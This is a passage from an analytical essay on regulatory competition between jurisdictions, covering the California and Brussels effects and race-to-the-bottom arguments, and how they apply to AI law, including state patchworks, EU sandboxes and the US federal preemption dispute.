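| $100 | 400,000 | $60 million | $40 million | Two versions |
| $100 | 700,000 | $30 million | $40 million | One version |

These costs probably also affect how the company lobbies at home. If compliance costs $50 per unit, the company already builds everything to the strict standard, so a strict rule at home would cost it nothing, while rivals that sell only at home would have to start paying $50 per unit too. If compliance costs $100 per unit, the company makes two versions. A strict rule at home would save it the $40 million for the second version but add $60 million in compliance costs, leaving it $20 million worse off. It will probably oppose the rule unless the rule hurts its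 rivals even more.

The company might also give up on the strict market. At $100 per unit, selling there costs an extra $80 million, with $40 million going to make 400,000 units comply and $40 million to maintain a second version. If the company used to earn $150 on each of those units, or $60 million in all, it would do better to leave. The strict government would then have protected its own citizens from the product but given the company no reason to change what it sells elsewhere.

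This may explain the carmakers' behavior. An exhaust-cleaning device adds to the cost of a car, but a company can fit the same device to every car it makes. An electric car is a different product, though most carmakers already build them, and many buyers outside California still want gas-powered cars. A carmaker that had to sell only electric cars in California would have little reason to want the same rule in Texas. So the California effect may work well for a moderately strict rule but fail, or even provoke a backlash, when the same state requires much more.

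### When the California effect is likely

Vogel and Kagan drew on later research to list four conditions under which the California effect is most likely:

1. The rule is a product standard.
2. The strict country's market is large compared with that of the less strict country.
3. Changing the rule costs the less strict country little compared with what it gains from access to the strict market.
4. The less strict country's main export market has considerably stricter rules than its own.

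The second and fourth conditions are distinct, because a country's biggest customer may well have lax rules. Canada shows the difference. According to Hoberg, Banting and Simeon, whose 1997 study Vogel and Kagan summarize, Canada tightened its car emission limits in response to changes in California and in American federal law. European buyers' demand for paper made without chlorine also led Canadian mills to install expensive controls, and British Columbia strengthened its regulations. Canada was lucky that its largest trading partner tended to have fairly strict rules. Hoberg and colleagues thought the pressures on Canada would have been quite different if Mexico had taken 80 percent of its exports instead of 3 percent.

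The third condition resembles the one-version calculation, except that a government makes it. When the European Community banned beef from cattle treated with hormones, the United States lost access to an important market but did not change its rules. Princen attributes this partly to the high cost of changing them. None of the four conditions guarantees the effect, and Vogel and Kagan claim only that they make it more likely.

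### Smokestacks, shoppers and taxes

Critics mostly accept that the California effect exists but argue that it covers only a small part of regulation. California can't easily ban a car on the grounds that the Nevada factory that built it emits smoke. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, whom Vogel and Kagan quote, points out that the factory also gains nothing by cleaning up on its own. Steel from a dirty furnace is "indistinguishable" from steel from a clean one, and a car is the same whether or not the workers who built it get paid sick leave. Vogel's argument depends mainly on firms having to comply or lose the sale, and process standards, which govern how a product is made, don't put them in that position.

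Swire writes that the California effect leaves out pollution from factories, quality standards for air, rivers and groundwater, and nearly all protection of natural resources. If a country cuts down its rainforest to produce goods for export, a ban on those goods is likely to count as protectionism under trade law. Swire concludes that the California effect is no reason to repeal federal minimum standards, and that where it does improve the environment, it is a reason not to set a federal maximum.

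People can also get around some product standards by driving across a border to buy the banned version. Fewer of the products in use will then comply, and shops that lose customers will lobby against the rule. This is a problem for a small state like Delaware, or for New York, where many people live near another state. Cars are an unusually favorable example for Vogel because a state registers the cars its residents drive and can refuse to register one that breaks the rule. Swire gives oil tankers as a contrasting example, because if California alone had required double hulls, shippers could have landed their oil in another state.

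Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, statistically analyzed what the states spent on reducing pollution of all kinds between 1977 and 1994. They found that California had at best a minor influence on the other states. This does not contradict Vogel's account of car emissions, but it suggests that California's leadership on cars did not carry over to environmental policy in general.

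Kahler questions Vogel's assumption that countries with large markets want strict rules. This is often true of the environment and consumer safety, since richer countries tend to regulate these more. But it may not be true of finance or telecommunications, where the United States has sometimes preferred looser rules, partly because its own firms lobbied for them. The pull of a large market could then spread looser rules. Kahler also thinks some rules cost too much. A firm may accept a stricter exhaust limit so that it can make one engine, but it is unlikely to want higher taxes at home so that it can fill in similar tax forms.

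Vogel had already conceded in *Trading Up* that the effect may be largely limited to products. Golub's later work on the EU, which Vogel and Kagan cite, supports this. Vogel and Kagan mainly reply that alliances of Baptists and bootleggers can also raise process standards. A company that has fitted expensive filters to its factories in a strict state gains if Congress makes its competitors in lax states fit them too, and companies in this position have often pressed for national rules. But before it buys the filters, the company may gain just as much by getting its own state's rule loosened. Vogel and Kagan leave open how far the incentive to seek national rules offsets the incentive to weaken state ones.

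They also mention ways strict rules can spread that don't depend on what exporters want. Governments can agree on common standards, as Genschel and Plümper, and Simmons, describe in banking. Multinational companies may use the same methods in all their factories, and campaigners can embarrass those that don't. David Sonnenfeld found that social movements, mostly in northern Europe, helped transform how companies made pulp and paper in Southeast Asia. But a 1992 Tufts University study found that many American companies protected the environment less well in their operations in developing countries than in their American ones, although a few were more innovative.

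The best evidence against a strict division between products and processes comes from labor rights. A worker's right to join a union doesn't change the shirt she makes, so by Scharpf's reasoning foreign customers should have no effect on that right. Yet Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash report that labor rights in a country depend heavily on labor rights in the countries it trades with, and more so than on its overall openness to trade. Some foreign buyers or governments apparently care how people make goods and can act on it. But workers are unlikely to benefit from this if their country's main customers treat their own workers badly.

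### When stricter is not better

Vogel argues that trade can make rules stricter, but takes no general position on whether this is good. The mechanisms he describes give him reason to be careful, because a rule that bootleggers helped to write may be strict mainly where it hurts their foreign competitors. Germany's strict minimum alcohol content for liqueurs, for example, kept out a harmless French drink. In such cases domestic producers gain, while consumers pay more and have less choice.

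Swire's test is whether a rule's environmental benefit outweighs the economic loss, and the answer varies from rule to rule. California's limits on car emissions probably pass. Dow reports that pollution from vehicles in the Los Angeles basin has fallen by 98 percent in half a century, though federal limits account for part of the drop. The European ban on hormone-treated beef is more contentious because the United States maintained that the meat was safe. The spread of a strict rule from country to country doesn't show whether it passes the test, since protectionist rules can spread in the same way as valuable ones.

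### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford developed Vogel's idea in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*, to explain why companies around the world follow EU rules even where no law requires them to. Her five conditions overlap with the four that Vogel and Kagan list but are broader.

| Bradford's condition | What it means | Closest condition in Vogel and Kagan |
|---|---|---|
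| Market size | Companies would lose too much by leaving | Large strict market |
| Regulatory capacity | The government has the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to punish violations | None |
| Stringent standards | The government actually chooses strict rules | Main export market is stricter |
| Inelastic targets | The people or things that the rule covers cannot easily move out of reach | Product standard, in part |
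| Non-divisibility | Following one rule everywhere is better for the company than following different rules in different places | Low cost of change, in part |

Regulatory capacity was missing from the earlier list. A large market gives a government leverage, but the government also needs officials who can tell whether a company is complying and fines large enough to hurt. The EPA of the 1970s had the leverage of a very large market but too few staff to enforce its air standards. Bradford also answers part of Kahler's objection by treating strictness as a separate condition. A large jurisdiction that prefers lax rules, as the United States often has in recent decades, will not produce a Brussels effect no matter how many consumers it has.

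Bradford's condition on inelastic targets goes further than the distinction between products and processes, because it concerns whether whatever the rule covers can move away. Consumers mostly can't, since few would emigrate to escape a food safety law, but a tax on financial trades may drive the trades to another country. By this test, a government can influence companies abroad even when its rule isn't an ordinary product standard. The EU's privacy law, for example, covers how companies handle people's data, even on computers far from Europe. Because the law protects people in Europe, a company that wants them as customers can't avoid it by moving its computers.

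Bradford describes three kinds of non-divisibility. Sometimes the law leaves a company unable to follow different rules in different places. Two companies cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so when the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the merger could not go ahead, although American regulators had approved it. Sometimes the obstacle is technical, as when a company can't reliably separate its European users' data from everyone else's. The third kind is economic and follows the same one-version calculation, in which making a second version would cost the company more than it saved.

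Bradford also separates two effects that Vogel's term tends to combine. In what she calls the de facto Brussels effect, companies follow the EU's rule worldwide without other governments having to act. In the de jure Brussels effect, other governments then adopt similar laws, often because companies that already comply ask them to. The appliance maker facing a cost of $50 per unit produces the de facto effect once it settles on one version, and customers at home get the safer appliance without a vote in their own parliament.

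But without a law at home, those customers get the upgraded version only as long as that costs the company less than maintaining two versions. Suppose better software cuts the cost of maintaining a second version from $40 million to $20 million. Upgrading the home units still costs $30 million, so the company could now save $10 million a year by going back to the cheaper version at home.

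## The case that competition between jurisdictions improves rules

Vogel's argument will mostly reassure people who want strict rules. Some economists and lawyers defend competition between governments even when it makes rules laxer. They compare governments to shops. A shop with competitors must pay attention to what its customers want, and few people complain when this leads it to cut prices.

### Choosing a town

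The comparison goes back to *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956), which argued that people reveal what they want from local government when they choose where to live. A family with children might pick a town with expensive schools, while a golfer might prefer one with a municipal course. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer each household can get to what it wants. Tiebout was responding to economists who thought governments had no good way to find out how much people valued parks or police, because anyone who expected to pay according to their answer would understate it and hope to enjoy the park at other people's expense.

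Suppose lifeguards across the country win higher wages, so taxes rise in towns with beaches. Residents who rarely swim must then decide whether avoiding the higher tax is worth the cost of moving. If enough of them leave, the country will employ fewer lifeguards, much as shoppers buy less of something when its price rises.

Tiebout assumed that people move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and live on dividends, so they needn't live near a job. He also assumed that no town affects its neighbors, though he knew this was unrealistic. A town benefits when a neighboring town sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease, and it suffers when a neighbor polices badly. Tiebout accepted that where such effects are large, "some form of integration may be indicated."

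*Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* (1992) describes a puzzle in the later evidence. Areas with many municipalities supplied public services more efficiently than areas with a single large one, yet many residents knew very little about their local governments. Both findings could be true if a minority of movers compare towns carefully, just as most shoppers benefit when a few of them check prices.

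### Investors as judges of company law

Ralph Winter's defense of competition between states for company charters relies on investors to compare the states' laws. Romano (2014), in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*, explains why Winter thought a low share price would discipline managers. If investors dislike the law of a company's state, its share price falls and raising money becomes more expensive. The company may then go bankrupt or be taken over cheaply, and either way its managers are likely to lose their jobs. Managers who foresee this will choose a state with good law, and states that want incorporation fees will supply it.

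Some scholars doubt that states compete for charters, since few try to lure companies away from Delaware. Romano answers that they compete defensively, revising their laws to keep local companies from leaving. Delaware also has to keep its law attractive because it depends on charter fees, which averaged 17 percent of its tax revenue between 1966 and 2000. Scholars still disagree about whether this competition makes the law better or worse (Kahan 2023, *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*).

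Romano's defense depends on company law having no significant effects on anyone other than managers and shareholders. An investor who dislikes the law where a company is incorporated can pay less for the shares or buy something else. People who live near a factory can't protect themselves this way, so competition over pollution rules needs a different defense.

### How Oates and Schwab's states choose

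*Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, a 1988 paper by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, models local governments that compete for capital, meaning the money investors put into factories and equipment. Each government chooses a tax or subsidy on capital and a limit on pollution. In the model, more capital makes workers more productive and raises their wages. Investors can put their money anywhere, and no jurisdiction is large enough to change what they earn elsewhere.

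Call the amount of capital per worker *k*, the pollution the state allows per worker *a*, and output per worker *f*(*k*, *a*). Investors can earn a return of *r* on each unit of capital in other states. If this state taxes each unit at *t*, they will invest here only until the last unit produces *r* + *t*. Workers receive whatever output is left after investors have taken their return and paid the tax. The tax revenue, *tk*, also goes to residents, so their income per worker is

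wages + tax revenue = [*f*(*k*, *a*) − (*r* + *t*)*k*] + *tk* = *f*(*k*, *a*) − *rk*

The tax cancels out, so residents end up with the state's output minus the return, *r*, that investors could have earned elsewhere on each unit of capital. This amount is largest when the state attracts every unit of capital that produces at least *r*, and any positive tax keeps some of those units away. The best tax is therefore zero, apart from a charge for the services factories use, such as police and fire protection.

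To illustrate the loss, suppose investors need $10 million a year from each factory. The first factory in a state would produce $18 million a year after materials, and the next three would add $16 million, $14 million and $12 million. An annual tax of $3 million per factory would leave only $9 million from the fourth, making it unprofitable.

| Tax per factory | Factories | Output | Investors' return | Tax revenue | Wages | Residents' total |
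|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | $60 million | $40 million | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| $3 million | 3 | $48 million | $30 million | $9 million | $9 million | $18 million |

The state collects $9 million from the tax, but wages fall by $11 million. Investors still get $10 million per factory, so residents end up paying the tax.

The state then chooses its pollution limit. A stricter limit makes factories less productive, which lowers wages. If moving from strictness 5 to 6 would cost residents $30 million in wages and they would pay $45 million for the cleaner air, the state should tighten the rule. If moving from 6 to 7 would cost $45 million and residents would pay only $30 million, the state should stop at 6. In the general model, the state stops where the amount residents would pay for slightly cleaner air equals the income they would lose.

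This choice is also best for the country. Investors earn *r* wherever they go and the pollution stays inside the state, so all the rule's costs and benefits fall on residents, and people elsewhere have no reason to want a different limit.

The two states in the prisoner's dilemma had a strong reason to undercut each other, because each factory they took from a neighbor made their residents better off. With no tax on capital, this reason disappears. The last factory to arrive produces just enough to pay its investors, so a state gains nothing by accepting dirtier air to attract one more. But if the state taxes each factory at $2 million, it may accept somewhat dirtier air to collect another $2 million. Oates and Schwab accept that positive taxes on capital distort environmental rules as well as budgets. Rules can also be distorted when residents have different interests, because a majority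 may choose the rule that suits itself. Oates later made a fairly modest claim for decentralization in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (2001), which gives decentralized governments an important role in setting standards "under certain circumstances."

### When a laxer rule is an improvement

Richard Revesz brought this model into American environmental law in a 1992 article. In *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz, 1997), a reply to his critics, he describes states as sellers of the right to locate within their borders and asks why competition between sellers, which is usually good for buyers, should be bad here. Just as a monopolist can overcharge, a state with no competitors might set stricter rules than its residents' interests justify. Competition would then make the rules laxer and the residents better off.

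States also differ in how much their residents care about clean air and in how many people a strict limit would protect, which is more in a city than in a desert. Meeting a limit also costs more in some places, since a factory just upwind of a mountain does more damage to the local air than the same factory on a plain. If one state would do best at strictness 5 and another at 7, a uniform rule of 6 is wrong for both. Letting each state choose would improve both rules by making one laxer and the other stricter.

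Revesz's critics had evidence that states do respond to one another. In a survey by the law professor Kirsten Engel, nearly a third of environmental regulators said their state had changed a standard when another state had a less strict one. Since research suggested that such rules have little effect on where firms locate, Engel argued that states were giving up clean air for nothing in return. Revesz replied that a small effect on location might still be worth having, and that nobody had shown the original standards to be right. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't show that the looser standards were better, which would require measuring what residents gained and lost.

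Revesz accepts that states sometimes act strategically and end up with bad rules. But he argues that those rules could be too strict as well as too lax, and that the remedy for overly strict rules would be a federal ceiling. He also warns that under a federal floor, states that can't compete by allowing pollution may compete by offering tax breaks or weakening other protections. With AI, this might be worth accepting. A state that can't waive safety tests might pay developers to come, which would lose taxpayers money, but the tests would still happen.

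### Three assumptions, tested on AI

Swire objects that Revesz's conclusion depends on three assumptions that rarely hold in environmental law: officials can measure a rule's effects, they do what citizens want, and the harm stays inside the state. Two examples of AI harm show how much each assumption matters. One is a hiring program that unfairly rejects older applicants, and the other is a model that helps criminals break into computers anywhere in the world.

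Swire lists four things that officials need to know before they loosen a rule: how much new business it would attract, how far wages would rise, how much extra harm it would do, and how citizens would weigh the wages against the harm. The harm from a hiring program is fairly easy to study, because officials can send it matched applications that differ only in age and compare the results. They have much less evidence for estimating how many attacks a new model will make possible. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) points out that people can put a general-purpose system to uses its designers never anticipated or tested. A central government would face the same uncertainty, so measurement problems don't automatically favor central regulation. Revesz does see a case for central research, because there is little reason for fifty states to repeat the same study of a pollutant. The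 same reasoning applies to testing an AI model.

Officials may also fail to do what citizens want. Rejected applicants are scattered and may not know that a screening program was used on them, while the companies that sell it know what a rule would cost them. Winter's argument relies on investors being able to refuse shares in a badly governed company. Applicants have no similar power, because the employer buys the program and anyone who refuses the screening loses the chance of a job.

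Revesz replies that companies lobby national legislatures too, and that their opponents may be even weaker there. Environmentalists who care about air in Massachusetts and water in Colorado have to agree on priorities before they can campaign together in Washington, whereas a company with factories in both states doesn't. Swire admits that he hasn't shown national politics to be better, though he suspects that disasters attract more media attention nationally and so help the public overcome organized interests. Corporate lobbying makes it harder to trust states to find the right rule, but it is a weak argument for moving the decision to the national government.

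Harm that crosses borders is a much more serious problem for the defense of competition. Most of the people a hiring program rejects probably live near the job, so a state that permits the program bears most of the damage. It can weigh that damage against its employers' savings, and its neighbors can decide differently. The model fits hiring reasonably well, despite exceptions such as remote jobs and national employers that use one program everywhere.

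The case for competition doesn't fit an AI model that helps attackers. Suppose a safety test would cost a state's AI developers $50 million a year and prevent $1 billion of damage worldwide. If 1 percent of that damage would fall inside the state, the test is worth only $10 million to its residents. Well-informed officials who care only about those residents will reject the test, even though its worldwide benefit is twenty times its cost. Tiebout's remedy of moving to another state fails as well, because people can't escape the attacks by moving to a stricter one.

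A state with no AI developers has the opposite incentive. It gets some of the protection from a strict rule while companies elsewhere pay most of the cost, so it may demand too much. Romano describes a general pattern in which governments provide too much when outsiders bear the costs and too little when outsiders receive the benefits. Competition can therefore produce AI rules that are too lax in states with developers and too strict in states without them.

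A central rule helps only if it covers harm that crosses borders. Revesz's best example is the federal Clean Air Act, which limited how dirty the air could be within each state. States found they could meet the limit by letting factories build taller smokestacks, which carried the pollution to their neighbors. In 1970 the United States had two stacks over 500 feet, and by 1985 it had more than 180. A national AI law that counted only harm to the country's own residents would leave other countries exposed, as the downwind states were.

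### Experiments and many centers of authority

Competition might also improve AI rules by showing governments what works. Justice Brandeis argued in 1932 that states could serve as laboratories for new policies, a year before he complained about a race of laxity. In *Environmental Federalism*, Oates describes how many state and local governments experimented with letting companies trade permits to pollute, which revealed flaws in the designs. He doubts that Congress would have created its successful national trading program for sulfur emissions in 1990 without these experiments.

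States could learn how to regulate hiring software in the same way. One might require audits while another relied on lawsuits, and researchers could compare how applicants fared. But this works only if somebody collects the results and if a failed experiment mostly hurts the place that tried it. A state that doesn't require safety tests for a dangerous model also puts people elsewhere at risk.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made a broader case for what she called polycentric governance, in which many centers of authority operate at different scales, each with some independence. They may compete, but they can also cooperate and learn from one another. Ostrom did not think small governments were always best. In AI, a city might decide how its police use facial recognition and a state might regulate hiring software, while national governments or an international body dealt with models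 that are dangerous everywhere. Swire also sees value in two levels of government regulating the same thing, because a company that captures one still has to deal with the other. He thinks this matters most where damage is irreversible.

Other writers defend fragmentation mainly because they don't expect it to end. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* describes incompatible rules as a reality companies must learn to deal with, and predicts that the important decisions will be made where banks, hospitals and city governments use AI. That may be good advice for a company, but the fact that fragmentation persists is not evidence that it produces good rules. The argument is also explicitly about adopting AI, where many of the harms are local.

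Hadfield and Clark want competition between regulators instead of between governments. (Clark works at the AI developer Anthropic.) In their proposal, a government would choose an outcome, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would audit the regulators and could make different licensing decisions from neighboring governments.

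In principle, this lets regulators compete over methods but not over how much safety the public gets. But a company that chooses and pays its own regulator may look for a lenient one, much as Cary thought managers looked for a lenient state. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to prevent this. Audits seem workable for accidents or biased hiring, which officials can count. They would be much less reliable for rare catastrophes, because a careless regulator could have a perfect record until one happened.

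### What AI sandboxes have shown so far

Governments have also begun to set up regulatory sandboxes for AI, modelled on the supervised testing that Britain's financial regulator introduced in 2016. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires member states to establish AI sandboxes and originally gave them until August 2, 2026. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) reviews their preparations as of June 2025.

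Spain opened its sandbox for testing early, in April 2025, after accepting 12 of 44 applications for the first round. The projects included a credit-rating tool, a system that transcribes emergency calls and a program that checks job applications against an employer's requirements. Spain plans to publish the resulting technical guides so that companies outside the sandbox can use them too.

These numbers show that some companies want the help, but not that the sandbox makes their products safer or gets them to market sooner. Ahern finds little research on how well sandboxes work even in finance, where regulators have used them for longer. Studies have linked the introduction of sandboxes to more venture investment in financial technology, but policymakers' reports are mixed on whether sandboxes increase competition. Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time and directly help only the few companies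 that get in.

Ahern expects some companies to look for the most lenient regulatory sandbox. EU countries have an incentive to attract AI businesses, and their regulators may interpret the same law differently. Under the AI Act, taking part in a sandbox should also have the same legal effect throughout the EU. A company could then go through a lenient sandbox in one country and use the resulting report in another, where officials must take it into account when they assess the product. Ahern wants the European Commission to issue common rules to prevent this.

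The potential gain from shopping is limited, though, because a sandbox can't certify that a product complies with the AI Act or generally excuse a company from other laws. Participants who follow the agreed plan and official guidance in good faith avoid fines under the Act, but people they harm can still sue. Ahern worries that these limits will make sandboxes unattractive, especially to large companies that can afford their own lawyers and testing. Giving regulators more freedom to waive rules would probably attract more applicants, but it would also give companies more reason to look for the most lenient country.

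## The case that many regulators produce too many rules

A company that sells a product throughout the United States can't escape a state's rules on that product by moving, so more regulators can mean more rules for the same product. People who make this argument worry that companies never build or offer some products because there are too many rules to satisfy. In the American debate, they call this mix of state laws a "patchwork."

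### From fifty legislatures to one product

The argument has three steps:

1. A company that sells nationally must satisfy the rules of every state.
2. When one version of a product is cheaper than several, the company builds it to the rules of the strictest large state, whose legislature then governs people who never elected it.
3. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a firm of any size, so it weighs most on small ones.

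State legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024, according to Levine (2025) in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute. Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* puts the number for 2025 at over 1,000. But fewer than 100 of the 2024 bills and about 11 percent of the 2025 bills became law, and many of those laws require little of developers. Some only direct officials to study AI, while others ban fake pornography or deceptive election videos. Levine worries most about laws that regulate AI models themselves.

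A rule about how a company trains a model is especially hard to confine to one state. Lawfare, a legal publication, compares it with California's rules on how farmers raise pigs. A farmer could raise some pigs for California and keep the rest as before. A developer that trains one model for the whole country can't follow a training rule only for its Californian users, unless it trains a second model at enormous cost. If it wants to keep those users, it will therefore follow California's rule everywhere. Levine calls this the "Sacramento Effect," after the state's capital. It is the same as Vogel's California effect, except that Levine considers it a drawback.

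The democratic objection is reasonable, since a voter in Ohio can't remove a legislator in California. But it applies to lax states too. If Ohio lets a company release a dangerous model without testing it, Californians bear part of the risk, and they can't vote in Ohio.

Small firms suffer most from having to follow many states' laws. Suppose, for illustration, that working out how one state's law applies to a product costs $30,000. Ten such laws cost $300,000, which is 10 percent of revenue for a startup with sales of $3 million and 0.03 percent for a company with sales of $1 billion. Levine adds that large companies have the lobbyists to shape such rules and may welcome them as a barrier to competitors. Legislators can avoid much of this burden by exempting small firms. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the main duties in a draft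 bill that members of the House of Representatives released in 2026 would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Exemptions are harder to design for laws on hiring or lending software, because many of the companies that use it are small. Dozens of Colorado startups and small businesses objected to the state's 2024 law on AI discrimination.

The first two steps of the argument are also in tension. If developers build everything to California's standard, they face one demanding rule instead of fifty different ones. A commentary in Fortune (2026) likewise argues that the feared patchwork bears little resemblance to reality because the leading state laws already work as national standards. The remaining complaint would be that California is too strict, which may be true, but having fewer regulators wouldn't necessarily fix that.

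### Local opposition as a race in reverse

Swire offers a reason why local governments might choose rules that are too strict. Suppose a waste dump would be worth $10 million a year to a region, of which $1 million would go to the host town in wages and fees. The town's residents would suffer $3 million a year in bad smells and lower property values. The region as a whole would gain $7 million, but the town would lose $2 million, so it refuses the dump. Every other town in the region refuses for the same reason.

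Ordinary politics makes refusal even more likely. Industry is usually better organized than the public in environmental disputes, but with a dump the neighbors have the advantage. They live close together, they know what they stand to lose, and local politicians answer to them. Swire calls this the race to the bottom in reverse, because the rules end up too strict instead of too lax. He doesn't think local opposition is always harmful, since it can offset the influence of developers who would otherwise get their way. Where both sides have a lot at stake, as in many zoning disputes, he expects each side to win at times.

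The closest parallel in AI is the data center, which creates noise and demand for power in one place but serves customers everywhere. The Stanford Review article suggests that a state could even use the threat of new rules to extract political favors from companies whose data centers can't move.

Laws on AI models fit the theory less well. A dump that one town refuses has to go somewhere else, which gives the next town a reason to tighten its own rules, but restricting a model in one state doesn't make it a bigger problem for the neighboring state. A town that refuses a dump can also still send its garbage to one elsewhere, whereas residents of a strict state lose the use of a model if its developer withdraws it. The mismatch between who pays and who decides does carry over, and it can lead a state without AI developers to require too much.

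### Rules that conflict and rules that repeat

The number of state laws matters less than how they fit together. Two rules conflict when a company can't obey one without breaking the other. They duplicate each other when the same work satisfies both. In many other cases, the rules differ but complying with the stricter one satisfies both. For example, if one state requires accidents to be reported within thirty days and another within ten, a company that reports within ten days meets both deadlines.

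Illinois and California have AI laws that largely repeat each other. California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of large, advanced models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. New York passed a similar one. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes how Illinois legislators borrowed elements of both for a bill that has since become law. A developer can probably reuse most of its California protocol in Illinois. Illinois also requires an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies. The audit adds a real cost, but it doesn't stop a developer from complying with California's law.

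The best American example of conflicting legal requirements is Colorado's 2024 AI law, though the conflict is only alleged. The law required AI companies to prevent their products from having a "disparate impact," which means disadvantaging people of one race or sex even though nobody designed them to. The Justice Department argues that this violates the US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which requires states to treat people equally under the law, because a developer could comply only by making its product treat people differently according to race or sex. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes a second argument, that the law illegally let developers discriminate to promote diversity.

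If the department is right, Colorado's demand was unconstitutional. But this conflict is between one state's law and the Constitution, not between two states' AI laws. It would have arisen even if Colorado had been the only state to regulate AI, so we can learn little from it about the problems of having many regulators.

Conflict and duplication also call for different remedies. When rules conflict, a higher authority has to decide which one applies. States can reduce duplication themselves by accepting one another's paperwork, without weakening anyone's protection.

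### How much the rules cost

Levine's paper is about opportunity cost, which is what people give up when they choose one thing over another. In the short run, regulation costs what governments and companies spend on it, plus lost output. In the long run, the losses also include inventions that never appear. This is a sensible way to think about the problem, but such losses are hard to count, and Levine doesn't estimate them for any state law. He cites forecasts that AI could add 2 to 10 percent to the world's output. These give a sense of how much might be at stake, but they don't measure how much of that gain state laws would take away.

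Levine's main evidence is a comparison between the United States and the EU. The seven largest American technology companies are together worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU. Of the world's 50 largest technology companies, 36 are American and 3 are European. In 2023, venture capital investment in startups was 165 percent greater in the United States than in the EU. Levine calls Europe's cautious regulation "a key culprit." But several of the largest American companies were already dominant before the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, and Bradford attributes Europe's lag mostly to factors other than its digital rules.

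The comparison also has little to do with fragmentation, because the EU's privacy law and its AI Act each set common rules for all member countries. If these laws have held Europe back, that is evidence against strict rules, and it would count equally against a strict law passed by Congress.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives more concrete numbers in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*. It reports that Meta devoted 590,000 engineering hours to complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, the equivalent of 355 engineers working for a year, but doesn't explain how the hours were counted. Meta had about 67,000 employees at the end of 2023, so this was roughly half a percent of its workforce. The Digital Markets Act is also a competition law for a handful of very large platforms, not an AI law,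 so the figure doesn't show what small AI companies spend on compliance.

ITIF also reports that the EU took $6.7 billion from American technology companies in 2024, and that American companies have paid 83 percent of all fines under the privacy law. However, companies that complied would not have been fined. A more relevant example from ITIF is Microsoft's decision to postpone the European launch of its AI assistant because it was unsure what the Digital Markets Act required. Critics of fragmentation worry about delays like this, but here too the uncertainty came from a single law.

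A better study would follow similar AI companies as more states passed laws, and record what each additional law cost them and which products they delayed or withdrew. It would also have to separate the cost of meeting the strictest law from the cost of meeting all the others. If the strictest law accounts for nearly all of the cost, preempting the rest would save companies very little. The figures from Levine and ITIF don't show whether a third state law costs a developer as much as the first or almost nothing.

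### The federal preemption dispute

The argument has shaped federal policy despite the lack of good estimates. In May 2025 the House began to debate a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states and cities from enforcing nearly all their existing rules on AI or passing new ones. O’Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, accepted that inconsistent rules were a problem but argued that the moratorium would end the experiments that lead to smarter policy. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) recounts that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to get a version through the Senate, which rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

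By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump acted without Congress by issuing an executive order. The order couldn't repeal state laws, so it directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge in court those that were more than "minimally burdensome." It also directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered a problem, and threatened to withhold some federal grants, including broadband money, from states with AI laws. The White House said it would not challenge laws against fraud or laws that protect consumers and children.

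The first court fight was over Colorado's law on AI discrimination, which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block in April 2026. On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). A federal court paused enforcement, and in May Colorado replaced the law before it had taken effect. The new version drops the mandatory bias audits and starts in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Rocky Mountain Voice, a local news site, noted that the constitutional questions would carry over to the new law.

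Colorado clearly yielded to legal pressure from a company and the federal government. Fear of losing business may also have contributed, since Governor Jared Polis had warned in 2024 that the original law could deter the industry. Other states seem to have been less intimidated. The Associated Press reported in June that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and it found no sign that the administration had withheld money from any state.

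In March, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens." Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill that month that would override state laws where they conflicted with its provisions.

A more detailed proposal came in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Mollenkamp reported that their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was 269 pages long. It would require large developers to disclose and address catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Members of both parties attacked the draft, and Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption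 a "non-starter."

In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. The bill would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors also want the bill's national standards to prevent a patchwork of rules.

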